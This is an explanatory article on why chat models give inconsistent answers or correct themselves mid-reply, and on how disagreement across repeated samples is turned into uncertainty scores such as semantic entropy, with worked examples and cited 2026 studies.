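# Inconsistent answers and self-correction as evidence of a language model's reliability

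## Why a model can give several answers to one question

A large language model is a program, built from a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give such a model a question and show the continuation as the answer. Two people who type the same question can get different answers, and sometimes a single answer starts out wrong and ends up right. People take disagreement as a sign that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and a correction as a sign that it can detect its own mistakes. Whether these conclusions are right depends on how the model produced the answer and how many answers people checked.

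A small test from January 2026 illustrates most of the problem. In *Google’s AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, written for the technology site Futurism, Landymore (2026) asked several AI products whether 2027 is next year. The free version of ChatGPT, then running OpenAI's GPT-5.2, first answered "No", then wrote "Wait — sorry, let me restate that clearly" and finished with the right answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began with "No", then contradicted itself by giving the date as January 15, 2026, and concluding in the same sentence that next year would be 2027. After writing "wait, let me reconsider that", it too ended on yes. Google's AI Overview, the summary shown above its search results, stayed wrong. It put 2027 two years away, "meaning next year is 2028, and the year after that is 2027". Google's Gemini 3 answered correctly at once.

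The test is a poor basis for ranking the four products because it mixes two phenomena. One is variation between attempts, where an attempt is one complete response to a prompt, generated in a fresh conversation. The other is self-correction, a change of answer within a single attempt without outside feedback. The ChatGPT and Claude responses show self-correction, but Landymore printed only one response from each, so they are not evidence of how much answers vary between attempts. A second attempt might have produced a plain "yes" or an uncorrected "no".

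Only the AI Overview has several recorded answers to compare. Storyboard18's *Google AI Overview wrongly states 2026 is next year, Elon Musk reponds* (2026) described a screenshot from early January in which the Overview said 2027 was not next year because 2026 was. Landymore reported two more answers, one saying that the current year was still 2025 and the other that next year was 2028. All three wrongly denied that 2027 was next year, but they reached that conclusion in at least two ways. Two are consistent with treating 2025 as the current year, while the third had the current year right but gave 2028 as the next.

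### One token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software called a decoder picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then scores the candidates for the next position. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes this loop in detail. The loop can only append text, which matters a lot for self-correction. Once a response begins with "No", the model has to continue from there and can correct it only by writing more. This is why corrections in chat tend to begin with "wait".

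The decoder can choose each token in two ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling uses a random number to pick a token in proportion to its probability, so a token with probability 0.4 is picked about 40% of the time. The random numbers come from a deterministic generator, so an engineer who fixes the generator's starting state and everything else in the computation gets the same text again. Ordinary users of a chat product can't control these conditions.

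Temperature is the setting that controls how far the choice spreads beyond the most probable token. It divides every score before the softmax:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the model is choosing its first word, only "No" and "Yes" are in the running, and at temperature 1 they split 60/40. The gap between their scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Dividing that gap by the temperature gives these splits:

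| Temperature | "No" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 55% | 45% |

A lower temperature gives more of the probability to the leading token, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. The order of the candidates never changes, so the setting cannot add or remove knowledge. In this example "No" is the wrong word, so lowering the temperature makes the model more consistent but less accurate. Products often add a cut-off such as top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. With that total set at 0.5, "No" would be the only token kept and "Yes" would never appear.

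Users care about the answer distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which a model, in a fixed set-up, gives each possible answer to a question. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that give it. Suppose the correct answer is "Yes", but the model opens with "Yes" in 40% of attempts and "No" in 60%. If it later corrects half of the responses that open with "No" and keeps the answer in all those that open with "Yes", its final answer is right in 40% + 30% = 70% of attempts. Judging the model by its first word alone would therefore underestimate its accuracy, at 40%.

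That sum has too many terms to compute directly for real responses. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> possible sequences of just twenty tokens. The practical method is to run the model many times and count how often each answer appears. Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026) use this method to build a food database in *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*. They ask a model for the same fact repeatedly and treat the replies as samples from a "model-induced answer distribution".

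### Temperature zero still varies

The same prompt can produce different text even when the temperature is set to zero. The formula would divide by zero at that setting, so software usually decodes greedily instead, which removes the random draw. Horace He explained why the text can still vary in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

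Computers round the numbers they store to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the order of addition depends partly on the size of the batch. The scores for one person's prompt can therefore shift in their last digits depending on how many other people are using the service.

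An older explanation for these varying answers was that the processor's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. Horace He rejects it for this case because the same matrix multiplication, run a thousand times on the same graphics processor, gives identical results. The server is deterministic given everything it is processing, but an individual user can't see all of that or hold it constant.

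To measure the effect, Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open-weight Qwen3 model. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the team replaced the arithmetic routines with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same. The new routines were slower. On a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 42 seconds with the faster of the team's two deterministic versions.

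Queens is in New York City, so the first difference between the texts changed the wording but not the fact. Eighty texts can give fewer than eighty different answers, so counting every distinct string as a distinct answer will overstate how inconsistent the model is.

Forks of this kind happen only when the two leading tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same sequences through a very small Qwen model, first alone and then in batches of 32, and checked whether the top token changed. It changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and at all 62 the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart, which for two candidates means a split no wider than about 51/49. The 60/40 split from the example would not have flipped in that run. Running the sequences alone again changed nothing, so batching was the cause. Number format also had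 an effect in a second comparison, where the top token changed 45 times in the 16-bit format float16, 320 times in the coarser bfloat16, and never in 32-bit arithmetic.

Sixty-two flips in 32,640 steps is a rate of 0.19%, but a response has many steps. If flips were independent, a 400-token response would have a slightly better than even chance of containing at least one. Before retraining the model to widen its gaps, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of its solutions to a set of school mathematics problems differed in at least one token between the two batch sizes. A different token can change the result, but it doesn't always. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the problem is worst in models that reason at length, where a rounding difference in an early token can make the rest of the chain of thought diverge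 and change the accuracy.

A run at temperature zero picks the top-ranked token at each step, and when two tokens nearly tie, server load can determine which one ranks first. The resulting answer is therefore no more what the model "really" thinks than an answer sampled at a higher temperature.

### What a chat product adds

Landymore tested products, and a product puts a fair amount between the question and the model.

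One cause is that a model has no clock and can fall back on its training data when it isn't given the date. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data, and in July 2025 "no" was the correct answer to the 2027 question. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* shows the same reliance on training data. It asked ten models in 2026 what year it was, and Mistral Large chose 2024 while Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose 2025. Chat products get round this with a system prompt, a text that the operator places before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) says that this text supplies the current date in Anthropic's apps, and that updates to it do not apply to the API, the interface through which developers call the model directly.

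In Anthropic's *System prompts*, the text for Claude Haiku 4.5, a sibling of Sonnet 4.5, contains the words "The current date is" followed by a slot for the date. In the January case, Claude's reply to Landymore used the same four words, followed by the correct date, so a missing date almost certainly did not cause the wrong "No". Asking the same question through the API with no system prompt would be a harder test.

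Search results are another input, and they can carry old mistakes into new answers. AIChief's *Google AI's temporal glitch confuses 2027 for next year*, which summarises a later report in The Verge, says the same error still turned up at times, and that the AI Overview cited Instagram and Reddit posts mocking its earlier wrong answers. These citations show that the product's earlier failures had become part of its input, though they don't prove that the posts caused the new errors.

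A new conversation in a chat app already contains text that can affect the answer, and this may include memory, the notes from earlier chats that the product adds to new ones. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude had memory on by default for individual plans by August 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude about an instruction missing from its published prompt. Claude's reply described further blocks, on memory, past chats and web search among other things, that are added to the prompt depending on which features are on. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence by itself, but the company's documentation is consistent with it. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *System prompts* covers one version for current models, used in some chats with web search off, and the versions for other chats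 are unpublished.

The product also determines which model answers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that from 11 December 2025 free users of ChatGPT got GPT-5.2 Instant by default, and that OpenAI had stopped routing their harder questions to a reasoning model. The Decoder describes Instant as the variant without reasoning steps. Landymore was using the free version, so he very probably tested Instant. A paying subscriber trying to reproduce his result could easily have reached a different model under the same product name.

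The setup behind a single ChatGPT plan also changed within weeks. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a cut in the default thinking time of GPT-5.2's reasoning variant on 10 January, a new system prompt for Instant's personality on 22 January, and an update to Instant on 10 February. Going by Claude's reply, the test took place around 15 January, between the first two changes. Later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* described a control for turning automatic switching on or off. By the autumn, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* listed one model for free users and another for most paying users. Paid plans offered a choice of thinking levels, and users who reached a limit could be switched to another model.

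This is why the definition of the answer distribution includes the words "in a fixed set-up". Two screenshots that show different answers to the same question may be draws from one distribution or from two, and they are evidence that the model is inconsistent only in the first case.

### Hidden reasoning and the visible answer

Many current models write out reasoning before the answer, and products usually hide it or show a summary. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a hidden trace is still a sequence of tokens, generated by the same loop as the answer, and that variation between traces may just be sampling over a longer text. Different traces therefore need not mean that the model searched through alternatives. Some products do run several candidates and choose among them, but they do this with additional components outside the model.

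Users can't see corrections a model makes in its hidden reasoning. A model can write "no", then "wait", then "yes" in its reasoning and show the user only "yes". Gemini 3's immediate right answer is equally consistent with a corrected mistake and with no mistake at all. If ChatGPT's mistake came from a variant without reasoning steps, it appeared in the answer because the model had nowhere else to work through the question. Whether a correction is visible depends partly on where the product puts the model's drafts, so counting visible corrections across products compares their displays as much as their models. In ChatGPT with GPT-6, OpenAI notes, a response may begin while the system is still thinking, so the visible opening may come before some of the reasoning.

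### Right, steady, dependable

Accuracy is the share of attempts that are correct under a stated scoring rule. Consistency is how often repeated attempts at the same question give the same answer, whether right or wrong. The two can easily differ. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models four-choice general-knowledge questions ten times each and called a model consistent on a question if at least nine answers matched. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 98% of the questions, but it was consistently wrong on 18% of all questions.

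In the same experiment, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the share of questions that the much smaller Llama 3 8B answered consistently from 53% to 11%, and its accuracy from 59% to 43%. For the 70B model, consistency fell only from 98% to 94% and accuracy stayed at 80.5%. Its probabilities were presumably so concentrated on one answer that flattening them changed few answers. Pinhanez and colleagues mostly used models with public weights, partly because commercial services may store and reuse answers, so ten identical replies could come from a single attempt.

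A model can make the same mistake in every attempt, so its answers can agree and still be wrong, and averaging them does not remove the shared mistake. When Izzard and colleagues took the median of repeated replies about the nutrients in foods, the typical error was still 31.9%. It fell to 10.1% when they added checks from outside the model, such as testing whether the parts of a nutrient add up to the whole and comparing the replies with web sources.

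Reliability is how dependably a system gives correct results over repeated use, including whether people can predict its failures. OpenAI has tested for dependably correct results with a strict measure called "4/4 reliability", which gives a model credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all four attempts. Two models with the same average accuracy of 80% could score very differently on this test. A model that is always right on four-fifths of the questions and always wrong on the rest would score 80%, while one with an 80% chance of being right on every question at each attempt would score about 41% (0.8<sup>4</sup>). A user who knew which questions the first model gets wrong could work around them, but the second model could get any question wrong.

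Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers at that confidence level that are correct. If a model's attempts split 60/40 on each question in a large set, and we treat that split as 60% confidence in the majority answer, the model is calibrated on that set when the majority answer is right about 60% of the time. A model that answered "no" to the 2027 question in every attempt would be consistent, but its consistency would be very poor evidence that the answer was correct.

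Three questions come out of the January test, and they need different evidence.

Neither variation between attempts nor its absence is enough to show whether a model is uncertain. Researchers have built measures of disagreement on the assumption that variation often reflects uncertainty, but the Feynman runs varied because of server load and wording, and the AI Overview kept its wrong verdict while its reasons changed.

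A model can correct itself without checking its work, even when it writes "Wait, let me reconsider that." In the 60/40 example, a model that simply drew its answer again after a wrong "No" would answer "Yes" 40% of the time. Corrections are therefore little evidence of reasoning unless they reach the right answer more often than that.

ChatGPT's mistake shows only that such a response was possible in that set-up in mid-January 2026. It does little to show whether the model makes the mistake nineteen times in twenty, or makes it once in twenty and happened to do so in front of a journalist. The same is true of other one-line puzzles that circulate as screenshots, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash.

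## How disagreement between attempts is turned into a measure of uncertainty

A program can ask a model the same question ten times and reduce the ten replies to one uncertainty score. Developers can use the score to decide which answers to show and which to withhold or pass to a person. Many of the formulas for computing it depend on first deciding which replies give the same answer. A mistake in that step can distort the score more than the choice of formula does.

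### From ten replies to one number

The program makes *n* attempts at the question, with random sampling switched on so that they can differ. It then extracts the answer from each reply, such as the last number for a maths problem or the chosen letter for a multiple-choice question. It groups answers with the same meaning and computes a score from the sizes of the groups.

Answers that are numbers or letters are easier to group than free text. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, used a rule that treats 26 and 26.00 as one answer. For free text, Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, a score based on grouping replies by meaning. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe its strict grouping rule, which puts two replies together only if each entails the other. This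 rule can separate two correct answers. If one attempt gives Richard Feynman's birthplace as Queens and another as New York City, the first entails the second but not the reverse, so they go in different groups.

Suppose ten attempts at "What is the capital of Australia?" produce "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. Grouping the answers by meaning gives seven for Canberra, two for Sydney and one for Melbourne.

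The majority share is the size of the largest group divided by the number of attempts. With $n_g$ for the number of answers in group $g$:

$$S = \frac{\max_g n_g}{n} = \frac{7}{10} = 0.70$$

Semantic entropy also takes account of how the remaining answers spread out. With $p_g = n_g/n$ for the share of answers in each group:

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80$$

The entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree and ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten differ. This version weights every reply equally. If the program has access to the model's token probabilities, it can weight each reply by its probability instead.

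Average pairwise disagreement compares every answer with every other:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(a_i, a_j)$$

In the simplest case, the distance $d$ is 0 if two answers are in the same group and 1 if they are in different groups. Ten answers make 45 pairs. Of these, 21 match on Canberra and one matches on Sydney, so the other 23 disagree and $D$ is 23/45, or 0.51.

| Sizes of the groups | Majority share | Entropy | Pairwise disagreement |
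|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 2, 1 (the example) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 7, 3 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (the example, ungrouped) | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.78 |

Agreement raises the majority share and lowers the other two scores. The majority share is the same whether the three dissenting answers name one city or three, but the other two scores change. The bottom row uses the same ten replies as the top one but counts "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as different answers, which makes the model look far less certain than it is.

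Some methods skip the grouping and use a graded distance. They turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for texts with similar meanings, and measure how far apart the embeddings are. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, a study of models that answer questions about images, point out that differences in wording then inflate the score. Suppose all ten replies name Canberra, five in each of two wordings, and the distance between the wordings is 0.2. Then 25 of the 45 pairs mix the wordings, and $D$ is 25 × 0.2 / 45, or 0.11, although all the replies agree. In the original example, the 12 mixed Canberra pairs would raise $D$ from 0.51 to 0.56 if answers naming different cities stayed at distance 1. To avoid this, Ta and colleagues group the answers first and then measure distances between the groups.

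Entropy and average pairwise disagreement also describe the question as a whole, while a user usually wants to know about one answer. A user who got "Canberra" and a user who got "Melbourne" would see the same entropy of 0.80, but seven of the ten attempts gave the first answer and only one gave the second. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, tested a score that averages the distance between the answer shown and each of the other replies. It identified poor answers better than semantic entropy on five of six small models.

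### Why spread should mean uncertainty

A single reply can't show how likely the alternatives were. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.2, one attempt will usually produce "Canberra". Over ten attempts, the probability that Sydney appears at least once is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. Repeated sampling therefore tends to reveal the alternatives that have substantial probability, and the frequency of each answer estimates its probability.

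If the model's answer probabilities are well calibrated, a wide spread of answers means a high risk of error. For problems that take several steps, there is also an argument that doesn't rely on calibration. Several routes can lead to the correct answer, while mistakes tend to be idiosyncratic, so the same one is unlikely to recur. *NoisyCoconut* (Jerge and Evans, 2026) traces this argument to self-consistency, a method that samples many chains of reasoning and takes the majority answer.

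Both arguments depend on assumptions that may not hold. Semantic entropy works only if a gap in the model's knowledge shows up in its token probabilities, an assumption that Ta and colleagues identify. A model that has learned a falsehood well will repeat it, so sampling won't reveal the error. The argument from reasoning routes also fails if most of the wrong attempts make the same mistake.

The spread also has to come from missing knowledge. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates three sources of uncertainty, which are ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and the randomness of decoding. It tests for them, respectively, by rewording the prompt, putting the question to several slightly retrained versions of the model, and comparing decoding settings. Repeated attempts at one prompt change only the random draws. If the question is ambiguous, the answers can spread as widely as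 they would if the model lacked the knowledge, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the score.

The attempts must be independent and use the same set-up. Scores can be compared only when the temperature is the same. If the model in the example picked among the three cities in a single token, halving the temperature would cut the expected entropy from 0.80 to about 0.35, even though the model itself had not changed.

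### How well disagreement predicts errors

Two results from 2024 made the idea popular. Farquhar and colleagues reported in *Nature* that semantic entropy tracks how often a model makes up answers to questions, and McCabe and colleagues note that this also held for the version that only counts replies. OpenAI ran a simpler check with SimpleQA, its set of short factual questions. It asked models the same question 100 times and compared how often the most frequent answer appeared with how often it was right. Accuracy rose with frequency in every model, and the match was closest for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

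Researchers have since mostly tried to reduce the computation these scores need or make them more precise. They usually evaluate the scores by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

Arana and colleagues tested a version that needs about as little computation as possible. They had each of four models answer 130 prompts five times and computed the entropy of the answers. AUROC was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.64 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o made few errors, so its figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.77.

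All five answers agreed in 421 of the 520 combinations of prompt and model, and the shared answer was wrong in 9.5% of those 421. In the other 99, the majority answer was wrong 61.6% of the time. The figures that Arana and colleagues give for different cut-offs imply that the majority was wrong slightly more than half the time even when four of the five answers agreed.

However, these results overstate how well the method tests factual knowledge. Thirty of the prompts asked for text that obeyed a rule, such as a sentence about the weather without digits. For these, the program recorded only whether each response obeyed the rule, so it compared verdicts of right or wrong instead of the responses themselves. AUROC was 0.96 on those prompts, but only 0.68 on school maths problems from the GSM8K collection and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. An AUROC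 of 0.96 is possible only if nearly all the rule-following errors came with disagreement, so more than half of the 71 errors on maths and multiple-choice questions must have been among the unanimous answers, where no measure of disagreement could find them.

Jerge and Evans found a similar relation between agreement and error in five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They got five answers to each question by adding random noise to the model's internal state. Across two sets of maths problems and MMLU, error rates were typically 40% to 70% when few of the five answers agreed and generally below 15% when all five did. Because the answers were produced by adding noise, the exact rates may not carry over to fresh attempts.

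In that experiment, a small DeepSeek model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.0% to 95.2% when it answered only the 31.4% of problems on which its five answers were unanimous. Agreement identified the questions the model was likely to get right, but did not improve any individual answer. Whether the higher accuracy justifies leaving the other two-thirds unanswered depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and on who handles those problems instead.

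The broadest comparison gives a less tidy picture. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 scores on questions of general knowledge, maths problems and programming tasks. Two scores built from pairwise similarities, Deg and EigV, came out best overall. Deg is essentially the average pairwise disagreement, and EigV estimates how many distinct answers there are. But the ranking covers only four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and it averages over very different results:

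| Model and task | AUROC of EigV | Another score on the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, trivia | 0.84 | 0.60 (probability of the reply) |
| Qwen3 4B, trivia | 0.76 | 0.85 (probability of the reply) |
| DeepSeek-V3, trivia | 0.57 | 0.58 (agreement plus self-assessment) |
| DeepSeek-V3, GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.81 (agreement plus self-assessment) |

The models in this table answered without writing out any reasoning first. For the Qwen model, a single reply and its token probabilities predicted errors better than repeated sampling did. For DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model in the comparison, disagreement was barely better than chance at finding trivia errors, presumably because the model repeated most of its answers, right or wrong. On the programming tasks, EigV scored 0.41 for DeepSeek-V3, no better than chance. Two correct programs can look quite different, so grouping answers by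 similarity is poorly suited to these tasks.

Reasoning before answering can greatly change how well disagreement separates correct answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, the disagreement score EigV had an AUROC of 0.46 for Qwen3 1.7B when the model answered directly and 0.88 when it reasoned first. Without reasoning, the model got almost every problem wrong, so there were hardly any correct answers to distinguish from the wrong ones. Disagreement seems to be most useful when a model can solve a fair share of the problems but makes mistakes on some attempts.

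The models in these tests were small, or at least a generation behind the leading ones by late 2026. This matters because the results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 suggest that disagreement may be less informative about stronger models, which make fewer scattered errors.

### What each further attempt adds

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how the value of agreement grows with the number of attempts. They used three open reasoning models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on 17 tasks. For every question they drew ten attempts, then repeatedly picked two, five or eight of them at random and used the majority share as the confidence score. These are the average AUROCs:

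| Attempts | Maths | Other science subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The first row follows from the definition, since a single attempt always agrees with itself. The second attempt therefore adds between 0.13 and 0.21. The third, fourth and fifth add about 0.02 each, and the next three add about 0.01 or less each.

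The experiment stopped at eight attempts, but a standard error calculation gives a rough idea of how much a twentieth would add. If the true probability of the leading answer is 0.7, the standard error of the majority share is roughly $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/n}$. That is 0.20 for five attempts, 0.14 for ten and 0.10 for twenty. Going from nineteen attempts to twenty lowers it from 0.105 to 0.102, a negligible change.

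Extra attempts are more useful when a model is nearly certain, because a rare alternative usually takes many attempts to appear. The next table gives the chance of seeing any disagreement if the model has one leading answer and one alternative.

| Probability of the leading answer | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 42% | 83% | over 99% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 23% | 64% |
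| 0.99 | 2% | 5% | 18% |

If a model gives two answers about equally often, five attempts will usually include both. But five attempts can't reliably distinguish an answer with a probability of 95% from one with 99%, and neither can twenty, even if they all agree.

Small samples also bias the entropy downwards, because answers that have not appeared yet contribute nothing to it. McCabe and colleagues compared estimates from ten replies with a reference value computed from 100 replies and their token probabilities, and found that the plain formula gave values that were too low on average. They borrowed a correction from ecologists, who face the same problem when estimating the number of species in a forest from limited sightings.

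The correction starts from the answers that appeared exactly once. If there are $f_1$ of them among $n$ attempts, the estimated coverage of the sample is $C = 1 - f_1/n$. In the Canberra example only Melbourne appeared once, so $C$ is 0.9. An estimator named after Chao and Shen then shrinks the observed shares and gives extra weight to rare groups:

$$H_{CS} = -\sum_g \frac{C p_g \ln(C p_g)}{1-(1-C p_g)^n}$$

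The coverage-based formula gives 1.00 for the ten Canberra replies, compared with 0.80 from the plain formula. McCabe and colleagues' version replaces the coverage estimate with one that also uses the similarity between replies. On a set of biomedical questions, this version cut the mean squared error of the entropy estimates for Llama 3.1 8B from 1.68 to 0.80.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a more accurate estimate of entropy does not necessarily detect errors better. Two estimates of the number of distinct answers, one proposed by McCabe and colleagues, flagged wrong answers at least as well as many of the leading alternatives.

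### Random draws or beam search

In a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, Fadeeva and colleagues object to random sampling itself. When answers are only a few tokens long, a model tends to repeat the same string. When a small Gemma model gave ten random replies to each trivia question, 30–50% of the shortest replies repeated an earlier one word for word. With so few distinct replies, two runs of the same test can give noticeably different scores.

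The repetition is useful because an answer's frequency estimates its probability. It becomes wasteful once a program can read token probabilities directly, because the program can then compute the probability of "Canberra" from a single reply. It still has to find the other answers the model might give.

Beam search does this systematically. At each step it keeps the *M* most probable partial replies, extends each of them, and again keeps the best *M*. It ends with *M* different replies and the probability of each. Fadeeva and colleagues then compare the answer shown to the user, $y^*$, with the replies $b_i$, and weight each by its share of the total probability found:

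$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\bigl(1 - s(b_i, y^*)\bigr), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(b_i)}{\sum_j p(b_j)}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of two replies, from 0 to 1. In one illustration, a model names Canberra as the capital of the state of Victoria in all five random attempts, which looks like complete certainty. The beam version gives a confidence of 0.90, which is still far too high for a wrong answer but reflects that the model had alternatives.

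Random sampling is right on average but noisy, while beam search has no random error but leaves out every reply outside its list. Fadeeva and colleagues derive a condition for beam search to have the smaller error, and simplify it to a rule that, with ten replies, it is enough for the list to cover 84.2% of the total probability. This rule is wrong because it uses the largest possible noise of random sampling where it should use the smallest. Suppose the ten beams cover 85% and all agree with the answer shown, while everything outside disagrees with it. The beam estimate is then off by 0.15, while an estimate from ten random draws is typically off by about 0.11. Coverage above 10/11, or about 91%, does guarantee that beam search has the smaller error.

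The case for beam search therefore depends on the experiments, which do favour it. On six small models and six sets of questions, switching to beam search improved or matched every agreement score in Fadeeva and colleagues' main comparison. They rated each score by how much the average quality of the answers rises when the most uncertain ones are discarded, on a scale where 0 means discarding at random and 1 means a perfect order. The distance-based score rose from 0.505 to 0.543 on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.477 to 0.478 on Qwen3 8B. Beam search got close to its best result with three to five candidates, while random sampling improved more slowly up to fifteen.

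The advantage disappears once answers reach about seven tokens. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which chat product users do not have. Fresh random attempts remain the practical choice for a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering.

### Adding the confidence a model states

A program can also simply ask the model how sure it is. Del and colleagues had their models report a number from 1 to 100 with each answer. With several attempts, they averaged the numbers that came with the majority answer. They then combined this average, $V$, with the majority share $S$:

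$$\text{combined score} = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}V$$

If two attempts agree and have stated confidences of 90 and 80, $S$ is 1, $V$ is 0.85 and the combined score is 0.925. If they disagree, $S$ falls to 0.5 and the combined score cannot exceed 0.75. The weights given to $S$ and $V$ made little difference, as long as neither was zero.

| Score | Attempts | Maths | Other science subjects | Humanities |
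|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Stated confidence from one attempt predicted errors about as well as agreement between two attempts, and better in science and the humanities. With eight attempts, agreement was still a worse predictor than stated confidence in all three averages. It was much better, however, on the AIME, an American mathematics competition (AUROC of 0.90 against 0.82), and on law (0.67 against 0.59), and slightly better in physics and engineering. The AIME figures are rough because the set has only 60 problems.

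Two attempts with both signals worked better than eight attempts with either one alone. This is probably because two attempts can only agree or disagree, which leaves many questions tied, and the stated confidence breaks the ties. Del and colleagues found that the two scores ranked questions most differently when there were few attempts, and more similarly as attempts were added. That fits with the small gain from the combined score after the second attempt.

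Long reasoning seems to weaken agreement as a signal. When Del and colleagues ran the open model gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort and compared results at equal numbers of tokens, agreement predicted errors much better at low effort. A long chain of reasoning can try and reject several answers before settling on one, so it may resolve some of the disagreement that would have appeared between short attempts. The same number of tokens also allows many more short attempts than long ones. Ou and colleagues saw an improvement when a small model began to reason at all, but the two results are compatible because they compared reasoning with none and did not hold the number of tokens equal.

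Self-assessment works less well for some models, subjects and wordings of the request than for others. Ou and colleagues found that it worked better in the Qwen3 models than in the Llama 3.2 models, and better in the larger model of each family. In DeepSeek-V3, combining it with agreement between attempts helped a lot on maths but hardly at all on trivia. Del and colleagues asked for a confidence figure in six ways, and the AUROC on maths ranged from 0.68 to 0.74 depending on the wording.

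AUROC measures only how well the scores rank answers, so a combined score of 0.925 doesn't mean the answer has a 92.5% chance of being right. To interpret scores as probabilities, a developer would have to collect questions with known answers, group them by score and count how many the model got right in each group. The result would hold for that model, kind of question and temperature.

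## When agreement hides error and disagreement is not ignorance

An agreement score measures how concentrated a model's answers are. People tend to read it as a measure of what the model knows, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time, or give different answers to a question it has all the knowledge to answer.

### The same wrong answer every time

Suppose a model's training text mentions Sydney alongside Australia far more often than Canberra, and the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.98 as the country's capital. There is an 82% chance that ten attempts will all produce "Sydney." A thousand attempts would produce about twenty other answers and estimate the 0.98 closely. But a model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.98 would produce the same counts with the names swapped. More attempts measure the answer distribution more precisely, but the distribution can't show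 which city is the capital.

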